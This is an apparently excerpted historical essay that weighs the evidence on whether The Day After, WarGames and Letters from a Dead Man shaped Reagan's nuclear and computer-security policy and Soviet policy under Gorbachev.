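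However, nobody seems to have produced the telegram, and Meyer called it a myth in a 2010 interview. He said that the sentiment came from a friend's letter, and that the story might have grown out of editing notes he received from the White House during production, perhaps as a joke. The story is therefore not good evidence of what Reagan thought, although Euronews repeated it as fact thirteen years after the interview.

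Meyer still believes that the film changed Reagan's mind, and he has another source. In an interview quoted in JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* (2023), he says that Reagan's biographer spent three years in the White House and saw him "flip out" only once, after Reagan watched the film. Meyer told The Outline that the biographer was Edmund Morris. But Morris became Reagan's official biographer in 1985, two years after the Camp David screening, so he could not have seen the reaction himself. He probably knew of it from the diary or from Reagan's staff. The diary is better evidence, and its phrase "greatly depressed" is milder than "flip out".

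Meyer is also unreliable about what happened next. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life* he writes that Reagan came to power believing in a winnable nuclear war, "Twenty million dead, tops", which is very close to a general's line in *Dr. Strangelove*. He then writes that Reagan flew to Iceland and signed the treaty there. The Reykjavik meeting in October 1986 ended without an agreement, and the two leaders signed the treaty in Washington fourteen months later.

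### Reagan before the film

To judge whether Reagan's policy softened after the film, we need to know what it was before. The table lists the main events before and after the screening.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1945 | Reagan, then an actor, plans to read an antinuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but his studio forbids it |
| November 1981 | He proposes the "zero option": no new American missiles in Western Europe if Moscow scraps its own medium-range ones |
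| April 1982 | He says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Summer 1982 | An American and a Soviet negotiator discuss a compromise on the missiles during a walk in the woods |
| March 1983 | He calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire", announces the Strategic Defense Initiative and offers equal numbers of missiles instead of zero |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner |
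| 10 October 1983 | **Reagan watches *The Day After*** |
| November 1983 | NATO holds its Able Archer exercise; Reagan hears the war plan; the first new missiles reach Western Europe and the Soviet negotiators walk out |
| 16 January 1984 | He gives a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

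Conservative accounts emphasise how early Reagan's policy took shape. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan had loathed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and followed one strategy throughout his presidency, which was to compete so hard that the Soviet Union would have to accept deep cuts. Secret directives of 1982 and early 1983 made negotiation with Moscow one of three basic objectives, and officials already hoped for a younger generation of Soviet leaders who might be more flexible.

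There is strong evidence that Reagan hated nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a researcher who at first doubted Lettow's view describes coming to accept it after twenty years of studying the records. Those records include the minutes of a December 1984 meeting, which give Reagan's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

But Lettow explains Reagan's aim better than the timing, because a plan to apply pressure first and negotiate later would fit almost any later softening, whatever caused it. Maar objects that accounts of this kind neglect domestic politics and play down how much Reagan's arms build-up created the movement against him. Lettow's account also doesn't rule out an effect of the film, since one would expect it to be especially depressing for a man who had feared nuclear war for decades.

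### The autumn of 1983

The opposite view takes its name from the political scientist Beth Fischer's 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*. She argued that Reagan's policy did turn around, starting with his speech of 16 January 1984, in which he said that the superpowers had "common interests and the foremost among them is to avoid war". Gorbachev took power fourteen months later, so he can't have caused the change. Fischer attributed it to a series of shocks in the autumn of 1983, namely the airliner, the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer.

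The diary gives her some support. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and George Shultz had just discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan had written down one of the main ideas of the January speech two months before he gave it.

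*The Day After* seems an unlikely source for Reagan's idea that the Soviets were afraid, because the film is about Americans and nothing in it suggests Soviet fear. According to CONELRAD's *Nuclear Landscape* (2010), Meyer, the director, fought ABC to keep it unclear who started the war. When a student in the film asks who fired first, his professor replies, "You're never going to know that."

The Soviet attack on the airliner is a better match, although it first hardened Reagan's language. He called the attack, which killed 269 people, "an act of barbarism". In his autobiography he wrote that if a Soviet pilot could mistake an airliner for a military plane, an officer close to a nuclear button could make a worse mistake. Like his comparison of the film with the briefing, this is a memory from years later, and by itself it is no stronger as evidence.

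Able Archer, an exercise in which NATO officers rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, is harder to assess. Gizmodo writes that the Soviet Union took it for a real attack and nearly launched its missiles, and Craig describes the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, in hospital with his finger on the nuclear suitcase. Specialists disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. American intelligence concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board found that judgement too relaxed and warned that relations might have been on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, using records from the Soviet bloc, argued in 2020 that there had been no real war scare.

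Whoever is right, Reagan could only react to what he knew. If American analysts were still underrating Soviet alarm in May 1984, he probably knew little about it in November 1983. Craig also mentions a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet officer dismissed a warning of American missiles. The Soviet government kept it secret for years, so it can't have influenced Reagan.

Reagan may also have decided to negotiate before most of these shocks. Jack Matlock, who wrote the January speech, had joined the National Security Council staff a few months before it. He recalled hearing at the time that they wanted him because "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets".

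In Brunet and Fryers (2023), *'Can anybody hear us?'*, the historian Luc-André Brunet thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but counts it as one of many factors that encouraged the reversal. That is a sensible estimate, though the evidence that the film was a factor at all consists of Reagan's diary entry saying it left him "greatly depressed" and his later comparison of the film with the briefing.

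### Protesters, allies and the 1984 election

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argued in Boston Review that political pressure had been softening Reagan's policy since 1981. Reagan wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where huge crowds were demonstrating against the new missiles. On the night Reagan announced it, an assistant secretary of state chuckled as he told a European campaigner that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners.

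Allied governments also pressed for serious negotiations, because they had to justify the missiles to the public at home. At the end of 1982 Shultz warned Reagan that the allies could not hold out unless Washington made reasonable proposals. By March he had persuaded Reagan to offer equal numbers of missiles instead of insisting on zero. Congress meanwhile funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and expected progress on arms control in return.

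Reagan ran for re-election in 1984. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the campaign plan, recalled that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for the president. That September his opponent, Walter Mondale, criticised him for never having met a Soviet leader, and Reagan invited the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to the White House.

The evidence that political pressure changed Reagan's policy is much stronger than the evidence that the film did, because officials who felt the pressure said so and linked it to particular decisions. However, some of them said so only in interviews and memoirs, and Shultz, who wanted an agreement anyway, had reason to tell Reagan that the allies demanded one. Pressure also doesn't explain why Reagan went further than his critics were asking. At Reykjavik he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, which most of his advisers opposed. His long-standing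 hatred of the weapons explains that better.

The film could have influenced Reagan indirectly by adding to public pressure on him. But polls taken around the broadcast showed that opinion on weapons did not change and support for the president rose, so Reagan had little reason to think the film had lost him votes.

### The treaty

The 1987 treaty looks much like the zero option, which Reagan had proposed almost two years before he saw the film. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, said the proposal was meant to make the talks fail. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, admitted that she had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept.

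The Soviets did accept, and a change in Moscow made this possible. Gorbachev had insisted that he would scrap medium-range missiles only as part of a package that included a deal on long-range weapons and missile defence. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) documents a meeting in the first week of February 1987 at which the Soviet military chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, still defended the package and doubted that the talks could progress under Reagan. Later that month Gorbachev told his colleagues that they should untie the package, as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

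Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the INF Treaty as all that Moscow could salvage from Gorbachev's proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, and as a "hugely unequal agreement" that he nevertheless thought was in the Soviet interest. Reagan had to push the treaty past Thatcher and conservative Republicans, but he was defending his own proposal from 1981, so *The Day After* isn't needed to explain his persistence.

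The INF Treaty also did not cover the intercontinental missiles that launch from the fields around Kansas City in *The Day After*. START I, which did reduce them, was still unfinished when Reagan left office.

One possible connection is a line by the screenwriter, Edward Hume, that blamed the crisis on the American Pershing II missiles in Germany, which the treaty later scrapped. CONELRAD lists the line among the last-minute cuts before the broadcast, so it may still have been on the tape that Reagan watched in October. But he didn't mention it in his diary, and he went ahead with sending the missiles to Germany a few weeks later.

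### Jim and Sally, Ivan and Anya

The best remaining case for the film's influence on Reagan is his January 1984 speech. Wittner found a draft of its emotional ending in Reagan's handwriting. In it, Reagan asks his listeners to suppose that an American couple, Jim and Sally, are sheltering from a storm with a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya. He imagines them talking about their children and jobs rather than the differences between their governments.

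No known draft or minute connects the speech with *The Day After*, though finding one would considerably strengthen the case. The film had depressed Reagan three months earlier, and it may have led him to end a speech about war with two ordinary couples. Hume had said the film was "simply about you and me", meaning doctors, farmers, students and their families. But Reagan had been a popular speaker for decades and already knew the appeal of ordinary people. The present evidence supports crediting the film with a feeling that Reagan recorded, and possibly with a slight change of emphasis, but not with any decision he made.

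## WarGames and the 1984 computer security directive

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David four months before *The Day After* depressed him. The case that *WarGames* influenced policy is much stronger than the case for *The Day After*, although the policy concerned computer security, not nuclear weapons.

In WarGames, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick nearly starts a war. He has his computer dial phone numbers in turn to find other computers, and one that answers belongs to NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America.

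### "Could something like this really happen?"

The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it the next day. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two screenwriters, had arranged the screening. The Reagans had often come to dinner at his parents' house when he was a boy. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he says he called Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her motorcade on the freeway. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) and the Reagan Library's record of the films the couple watched both list the screening.

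Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that nobody spoke until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he himself had used the ring from a soda can to get a payphone to work, as Broderick's character does in the film.

The main source for what happened next is the journalist Kaplan (2016), whose *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* draws on interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. He also tells the story at length in his book *Dark Territory*. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he described the plot and asked General Vessey of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

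A week later, Vessey told Reagan, "the problem is much worse than you think". His answer came from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he assumed that those countries could learn to do the same to American ones.

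Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies. They ended on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145.

### What the directive ordered

The White House's 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, required the government to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive information in proportion to the threat. Agencies were to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, the kind of connection the boy in the film uses.

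A steering group under the president's national security adviser would oversee the work, and a committee below it would write the detailed policies. The Secretary of Defense became the government's "executive agent" for computer security, and the director of the NSA became its "national manager". The director could look for weaknesses in agencies' systems and had to approve their security standards and equipment. Latham, whom Kaplan names as the main author, made the holder of his own post, an assistant secretary of defense, the chairman of the policy committee.

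Under the directive, the government would only encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities unless the head of that department agreed. This is narrower than Kaplan's description, which says that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. But the NSA, a military intelligence agency, would still set security standards for civilian departments.

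### Did the film cause it?

Reagan certainly saw the film, but the evidence linking it to the directive is weaker. According to the daily diary, he spent 44 minutes on the morning of 8 June with congressional leaders, discussing a recent economic summit and the American position in the arms talks. That fits Kaplan's account, but the diary is a log of meetings and movements, so the evidence for the question and Vessey's reply is largely what participants told Kaplan decades later.

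Papers from the time describe a more ordinary origin for the directive. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), from the files of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), contains a draft and a routing sheet. According to the sheet, a National Security Council staff member convened a working group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. Neither the sheet nor the draft mentions the film, Vessey or the president's question.

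The 1977 policy was mainly about preventing eavesdropping. A CIA comparison of the two texts describes its purpose as protecting unclassified information sent by microwave radio, which an enemy could intercept, and encrypting anything more sensitive. The policy also set up a group to review, and if necessary block, Soviet purchases and leases of property that could threaten American communications. It had no specific rules for computers, and the NSA's draft added them.

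The addition of computers to the directive could have come from Reagan's question, since *WarGames* is also about computers, or as easily from officials who saw that computers and phone lines were merging. CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee Computer Security Subcommittee* (1983) shows the intelligence agencies' specialists discussing the latest draft of their own new computer rules and a proposal to include telecommunications in them. They were planning their next meeting for 21 June, so that work had almost certainly begun before Reagan raised the subject.

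The computer provisions then nearly disappeared. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* warned that every agency would have to use the NSA's standards, and questioned the "legal propriety" of giving the military such a role. The CIA's deputy director got a draft that covered only communications. But by February 1984 the NSA had written another containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version", according to CIA (1983) correspondence that continues into that month. If Reagan's interest in the film had been driving the work, the computer provisions should have been the least likely to be cut. Perhaps someone used his question to get them restored, but there is no evidence of that in these papers.

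Other parts of the government also wanted a policy. In October 1983 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, called for a comprehensive one in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), and a House subcommittee published a report on computer security the following April. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) later judged the directive a positive step that was in line with the subcommittee's main recommendations. These efforts all came after *WarGames*, a hit in the summer of 1983, so the film may have partly influenced them. Even without it, the government would probably have written a similar policy within a few years. The film most likely brought the subject to the president's attention and led to the directive being issued sooner.

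Weinberg rejects the idea that films changed Reagan's policies towards the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. That doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computers, and Weinberg agrees that Reagan talked to members of Congress about *WarGames*.

### The expert behind the film

*WarGames* was plausible because its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, who knew computer security well. He was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the military. In April 1967, Ware asked in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware 1967) whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network. A computer locked in a room was fairly safe, but once people could connect to it from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and read whatever it held.

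Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, went to see Ware around 1980. They had learned from a hacker how to find computers by automatic dialling, but they doubted that the military would leave NORAD's open to the phone network. Ware, who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer, told them it was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a way in. "The only computer that's completely secure," he added, "is a computer that no one can use."

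Kaplan writes that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades, but Ware's own account is more positive. In the late 1960s he chaired a Defense Department committee on computer security, and the government kept its report classified for nine years before RAND republished it in 1979. Ware (2000) wrote in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* that the report had launched computer security within the department. Specialists had therefore listened to Ware, but by Kaplan's account his concerns did not reach senior policymakers until Reagan saw the film.

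Vessey could answer within a week because of those specialists. Latham was an old friend of Ware's, and Ware had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board. Reagan's question and the answer he got therefore both came partly from Ware, so Vessey's reply was not a fully independent check on the film, although Latham also knew from the NSA's own operations that such break-ins worked.

### The clip in Congress and the computer-crime laws

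Popular accounts often confuse the directive with the first federal laws against hacking. The entertainment site Throwbacks, for example, says that Reagan led the push for a "Computer Fraud Abuse Act of 1984" after seeing the film. Congress passed its first anti-hacking law in October 1984, as part of a large crime bill, and passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. The directive set rules for how government agencies protected their own systems, while the laws punished people who broke into them.

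| Measure | What it did | Connection with *WarGames* |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 145 (September 1984) | Set security policy for government systems and put the NSA's director in charge | Reagan's question to Vessey, by Kaplan's account |
| Computer-crime provisions (October 1984) | Made some kinds of unauthorised access to computers a federal crime | Members of Congress watched clips and discussed the film |
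| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Extended the 1984 provisions | Indirect, through the earlier law |
| Computer Security Act (1987) | Gave a civilian agency the job of setting standards for unclassified federal systems | Indirect, as a reaction to the directive |

Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees had watched clips of *WarGames* at key hearings on the 1984 provisions. According to Throwbacks, members called the film "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". They were right about the dialling, which real hackers used, but their description didn't cover the rest of the plot.

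In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. One of them, aged 17, testified to a House subcommittee that September. The film probably helped members and reporters picture what he had done, but his case would have attracted their attention anyway, so it is hard to say how much the clips contributed to the law.

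### The teenager and the spy

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) calls *WarGames* the first popular film to show the now familiar hacker character. Bankston thinks this image of a lone young man breaking into things has also spread a false stereotype, because many hackers break no laws. Viewers could reasonably have concluded that the main danger to military computers was a clever, bored boy who meant no harm.

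Latham and his colleagues were worried about foreign nations, which the directive says were already using the technology to exploit electronic systems "extensively", and about terrorists and criminals, who could use it too. The directive doesn't mention curious teenagers like the film's hero. Nobody seems to have asked cinemagoers in 1983 who they thought was attacking the government's computers, so whether the film misled them is unknown.

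The image of intruders as mischievous boys fits the criminal laws much better than it fits the directive. The threat of prosecution may well deter a teenager in Milwaukee, whom the FBI can find and a court can punish, but it does very little to deter a Soviet intelligence officer in Moscow. Still, the laws were not a mistake caused by a film, since they also apply to thieves and dishonest employees. They would have been a poor substitute for the directive, though, and a public that held this image might not have seen why the government needed both.

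The directive also left out half of the film's story, which Lasker says was a warning against taking humans "out of the loop" in decisions about nuclear weapons. James Hartinger, the general in command at NORAD, liked this message when he met the writers, and told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to save time. Weinberg took Nancy Reagan's question after the film to be about a computer malfunction nearly causing a nuclear disaster, but by the time it reached Latham, the question was whether an outsider could break in. Latham's answer, that the problem was worse than the president thought, therefore did not mean that a hacker could start a war.

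David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims that the superpowers put more people in the loop because of the film. Directive 145 does not support his claim, since it covers protecting information and has no rules on launching missiles. The Washington Times (2018) connects the film with Reagan's fear of an accidental launch and his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan had announced that missile shield before he saw *WarGames*, so the film can at most have strengthened his commitment.

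### Congress takes the authority back

The directive's committee was at work by December 1985, although MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns stopped it from ever forming. The committee appears that month in the CIA's *SIG(I) on CI and Security Matters*, an agenda for a meeting of security officials. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which covered federal computers and telecommunications.

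The law barred the NSA from spying on Americans, and Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, did not want a presidential directive to give the agency a say over their computers. He sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Department of Commerce, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems. The NSA kept an advisory role. In its comparison, the CIA had warned in advance that the directive would severely curtail the Bureau's work, and had objected to military control much as Brooks did. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) confirms that President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990. The revised directive applied only to national security systems.

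### A question that one office could answer

Reagan asked Vessey a narrow, factual question, whether someone could break into the military's computers, and one office in the Pentagon knew enough to answer it within a week. Reagan also had the power to fix the problem himself, because he could order agencies to secure their own machines without a treaty or, at first, a vote in Congress. *The Day After* left him with the question of whether deterrence was worth its risks, which no office could answer by checking facts.

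A narrow question does not change policy by itself, however. *Fail-Safe* also raised one, whether a faulty machine could send bombers to Moscow. The Air Force answered that its safeguards made this impossible, which gave officials no reason to change policy. In 1983 the official who had to reply believed the danger was real and came from the NSA, which had the skills to deal with it and stood to gain authority. Officials who wanted a computer policy now had a president asking about one. Without them, his question might have ended as an amusing story about a film.

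The historian of science David Kirby uses the term "The WarGames Effect" for cases in which scientists advise on a film partly to win attention or money for a danger they already worry about. He told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on a collision course with Earth, wanted people to stop giggling at the subject, and that public hearings followed. This case fits the pattern because astronomers can search for such objects and a government can pay for the search. But Kirby chose his examples because scientists had worked on the films, and a list of successes is little evidence of how often the method fails.

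## Nuclear catastrophe films in the Soviet Union

Some American conservatives objected to *The Day After* because Soviet citizens would not see it. They argued that the film might turn American voters against new missiles, while the Soviet government would never let a film do the same to its own public. The *New York Post* accused the director, Nicholas Meyer, of doing Yuri Andropov's work for him. Overpeck describes a wider conservative fear that the broadcast would push Americans towards policies harmful to their country.

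The objection concerns elections as well as censorship. Suppose a film lowers support for a new missile from 55% to 45% in both the United States and the Soviet Union. The House of Representatives, whose members face voters every two years, might then refuse to pay for the missile. The Politburo, the committee that governed the Soviet Union, could build its own anyway. So even if the film were broadcast in the Soviet Union, it would affect policy less there than in the United States, unless it also influenced the few people who made the decisions.

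Surveys found no fall in American support for weapons after *The Day After* was broadcast, so the film did not do the damage its critics feared. But they could not have known that beforehand, and another film might do such damage. Representative Elliott Levitas of Georgia and 91 co-sponsors introduced a House resolution urging ABC and two government agencies to get the film onto Soviet television. Soviet viewers saw it three and a half years after Americans did.

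### One showing in 1959, and a film people could only read about

The American nuclear film *On the Beach* had reached Moscow long before that. Langbart lists Moscow among the cities where the studio planned to open it on 17 December 1959. United Artists' *On the Beach* (1959), a booklet for cinema managers, has a photograph of the film's star, Gregory Peck, at the Moscow showing. TCM's *On the Beach* calls the film the first American one to have a premiere in the Soviet Union.

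The showing of *On the Beach* in the Soviet Union was a special event, and the film never had a commercial release there, according to *A Gloomy Film but Ava at Her Best*, an article from Johnston County, North Carolina, where the film's star Ava Gardner was born. The showing let the studio advertise a worldwide premiere and let the Soviet government look interested in peace, though almost nobody in the country saw the film.

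*'More powerful than The Day After'* (Kozovoï, 2019), a history of the making of *Letters from a Dead Man*, quotes Brians and the Russian critic Vladimir Gakov on an "unspoken taboo" among Soviet authors against stories of a future nuclear holocaust on Earth.

Soviet newspapers covered *The Day After* in 1983, although Soviet television did not show it at the time. *Izvestia* published an article on 21 November, the day after the American broadcast, and two days later *Pravda* published one about the new television film "that shook America". The weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran a headline calling it a film that had survived crucifixion by censorship, presumably meaning ABC's cuts.

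In January 1987 ABC announced that it had sold the Soviet rights to the film. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets License ABC Film About Nuclear Horror*, the Soviet broadcaster, Gostelradio, had opened the talks about five weeks earlier. It agreed that the translation would follow ABC's script accurately and that the telecast would include no added commentary. These terms mattered because the film leaves open who started the war, and a few altered lines or a presenter's remark could have settled the question for viewers. Soviet television broadcast the film on 29 May 1987.

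### Letters from a Dead Man

By then the Soviet Union had made its own nuclear war film, Konstantin Lopushansky's *Letters from a Dead Man*. In it, an elderly Nobel prizewinner named Larsen lives in the basement of a ruined museum with his dying wife and some of the museum's staff, and writes letters to his missing son. Above ground, black marketeers in gas masks trade medicine and play roulette among the rubble.

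The authorities are moving people permanently into a central bunker. They refuse to take a group of orphans whom the war has shocked into silence, and Larsen learns that they may refuse him too because of his age. He stays with the children and makes them a Christmas tree out of sticks and candles. After he dies, they walk out together into the wasteland to look for other survivors, as he told them to.

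In one letter Larsen says the war began when a computer error ordered a first strike. An operator noticed the mistake but reached the machine seven seconds too late to cancel it, because the cup of coffee he was carrying slowed him down. Larsen states this as fact, but it is only his theory. The cause is an accident, as in *Fail-Safe*, and the film accuses neither superpower of planning the war.

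Summaries of the film differ on where the accident happens. MIFF's *Letters From a Dead Man*, a note from the Melbourne film festival, describes the operator as a Soviet technician, but the characters' names, such as Larsen, Eric and Theresa, suggest a Western city. If the film is set in the West, that would have made it easier for censors to accept. The Soviet government had also kept its 1983 false alarm secret, so viewers had little reason to connect the story with Soviet computers.

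The film still contradicted official positions. In it, the state admits its chosen people to shelters and abandons children, and the gas masks and shelter equipment resemble those of the Soviet civil defence programme. According to Dmitri Yazov, who became defence minister in 1987, the Soviet military still believed in the mid-1980s that it could prevail in a nuclear war, but the film shows nothing resembling victory.

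Lopushansky and his co-writers spent about three years rewriting the script before they could make the film. One of them, Vyacheslav Rybakov, had been in trouble with the KGB over anti-Soviet writing, which may have added to the delay. But they had a powerful supporter in Anatoly Gromyko, a historian whose father, Andrei, was foreign minister until 1985. Anatoly's support helped the Leningrad studio Lenfilm produce the first Soviet film about the aftermath of a nuclear war.

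Lopushansky's film opened on 15 September 1986, less than five months after the Chernobyl explosion. In *Pisma Mertvogo Cheloveka*, Erickson calls it "undoubtedly inspired by the Chernobyl incident" and describes its subject as a nuclear meltdown in a Soviet village. Both claims are wrong, because Lopushansky shot the film before the accident and it is about a war. Still, many Soviet viewers must have watched it with Chernobyl in mind, so any fear they felt afterwards could have come from the film or the accident.

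### What Soviet viewers thought

Most surviving evidence of Soviet reactions comes from newspapers that the state or the Communist Party controlled. *Izvestia* reviewed *Letters from a Dead Man* two weeks before it opened, under the headline "A Test of Humanity". In February 1987 *Sovetskaya Kultura* printed a review headed "A Shock!" by a Muscovite named Masharova, who seems to have been an ordinary viewer.

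Her shock may have been sincere, but an editor chose to print it. Someone who found the film defeatist, or who asked why the Soviet Union needed so many missiles itself, would have been less likely to appear in the paper. Printed reactions therefore show which opinions the authorities were willing to circulate, but not how common they were. The record of what the state allowed people to watch is more reliable, because state control doesn't distort the fact that a film opened in cinemas.

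Audience figures are also doubtful. Recent accounts give *Letters from a Dead Man* more than 15 million Soviet viewers. Kozovoï notes that the government published no box-office statistics, and that unofficial figures for the most popular films clearly do not include this one. The film could have drawn that many viewers and still been left out, because the biggest Soviet hits sold several times as many tickets.

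Nobody seems to have surveyed Soviet viewers before and after either film, as American researchers did with *The Day After* in 1983. The country had no national centre for opinion polling until the end of 1987. It is therefore impossible to say whether the films made Soviet viewers more worried about nuclear war or made them feel less able to influence events.

Western critics wrote more freely, but about their own reactions. In February 1987 the American cable channel WTBS showed *Letters from a Dead Man* during a week of programmes competing with *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. This was three months before Soviet television showed *The Day After*. *And Turner Launches a Counterattack on WTBS*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, told readers, "You may never see a bleaker film." A *New York Times* critic later found the Soviet film too contrived to be convincing, but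 valued it for removing ideology from the subject.

### Openness or propaganda?

The broadcast of *The Day After* fits Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, under which the state tolerated franker discussion. This change appeared early in the film industry. In *The Lost Movies*, von Geldern describes the Filmmakers' Union congress of May 1986, where delegates voted out the whole leadership in front of the Politburo. They chose Elem Klimov as their new head. His film about Rasputin's court had waited years for a Soviet release.

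But the broadcast also suited the government's campaign against American weapons. Gostelradio was negotiating for the film in December 1986, the same month the Kremlin announced that it would resume nuclear tests after the first American test of 1987. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, and the announcement blamed President Reagan's refusal to do the same, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*.

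In March 1987 *Pravda* marked the fourth anniversary of Reagan's missile defence speech with an article, "Sad Jubilee". The Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report* (1987), an American government collection of translations, includes it along with several pieces by the state news agency TASS criticising American space weapons. The day before the film aired, *Sovetskaya Kultura* ran an article headlined "The Day After Is Nuclear-Free!" ABC's contract kept commentary out of the telecast but did not stop newspapers from publishing it.

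In December 1985 Soviet officials complained to ABC's Moscow bureau chief about the plans for *Amerika*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Amerika’ Takes Flak From Soviets* (1986). A year later they were buying *The Day After* from the same network. The Soviet government seems to have been choosing stories that suited it, although most governments would object to being portrayed as an occupying power, as the Soviet Union was in *Amerika*.

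The timing makes propaganda a likely motive for buying the film, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The government had at least as strong a propaganda motive in November 1983, when the first new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, but did not broadcast the film then. The film was also poorly suited to propaganda because its news bulletins report a blockade of West Berlin and a Soviet invasion of West Germany, and the contract barred Gostelradio from rewriting them. The government probably wanted the film for its disarmament campaign and accepted ABC's terms because censorship was already loosening.

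The openness had a limit. *The Day After* shows the destruction of Kansas City, and *Letters from a Dead Man* probably shows a ruined city somewhere in the West. Neither shows a Soviet city after an attack, so Soviet viewers had to imagine the kind of damage to their own farms and hospitals that American viewers had seen on screen.

### What influenced Gorbachev

If Soviet voters could not change policy, a film could influence it only through Gorbachev and his advisers, and the dates make that unlikely.

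| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1983 | Soviet newspapers write about *The Day After* |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| November 1985 | He meets Reagan in Geneva |
| January 1986 | He proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| April 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor explodes |
| September 1986 | *Letters from a Dead Man* opens |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev separates medium-range missiles from his other demands |
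| May 1987 | Soviet television shows *The Day After* |

Gorbachev had adopted abolition as a goal before either film reached the Soviet public, and he had made the concession that led to the 1987 treaty before *The Day After* aired in the Soviet Union. He could have watched one of the films privately beforehand, as Reagan did, but there is no known record that he did.

The records show other influences on Gorbachev. *Bringing Down the Walls* (Savranskaya, 2014) begins with Reagan's letter of March 1985, which mentioned eliminating nuclear weapons and touched Gorbachev with its personal tone. After meeting Reagan in Geneva, Gorbachev could no longer believe that Reagan would start a war. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists had been arguing that missile defence would not work. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked the Politburo about Reagan's planned missile shield, "Maybe we should stop being afraid of SDI?"

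Chernobyl shook Gorbachev. It gave him an idea of what even a limited nuclear war in Europe would do, and by Savranskaya's account it made disarmament more urgent and led him to invite Reagan to Reykjavik. People have claimed this kind of effect for *The Day After*, but the evidence is much better for Chernobyl. The accident strengthened an aim Gorbachev already had, since he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months earlier.

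The influence of nuclear winter research is less certain. Soviet scientists had taken part in Sagan's conference, so Gorbachev's advisers could have known the theory. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said the models had been a great stimulus to act. But he was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, had good reason to present his policy as a response to science, and didn't link the research to any particular decision.

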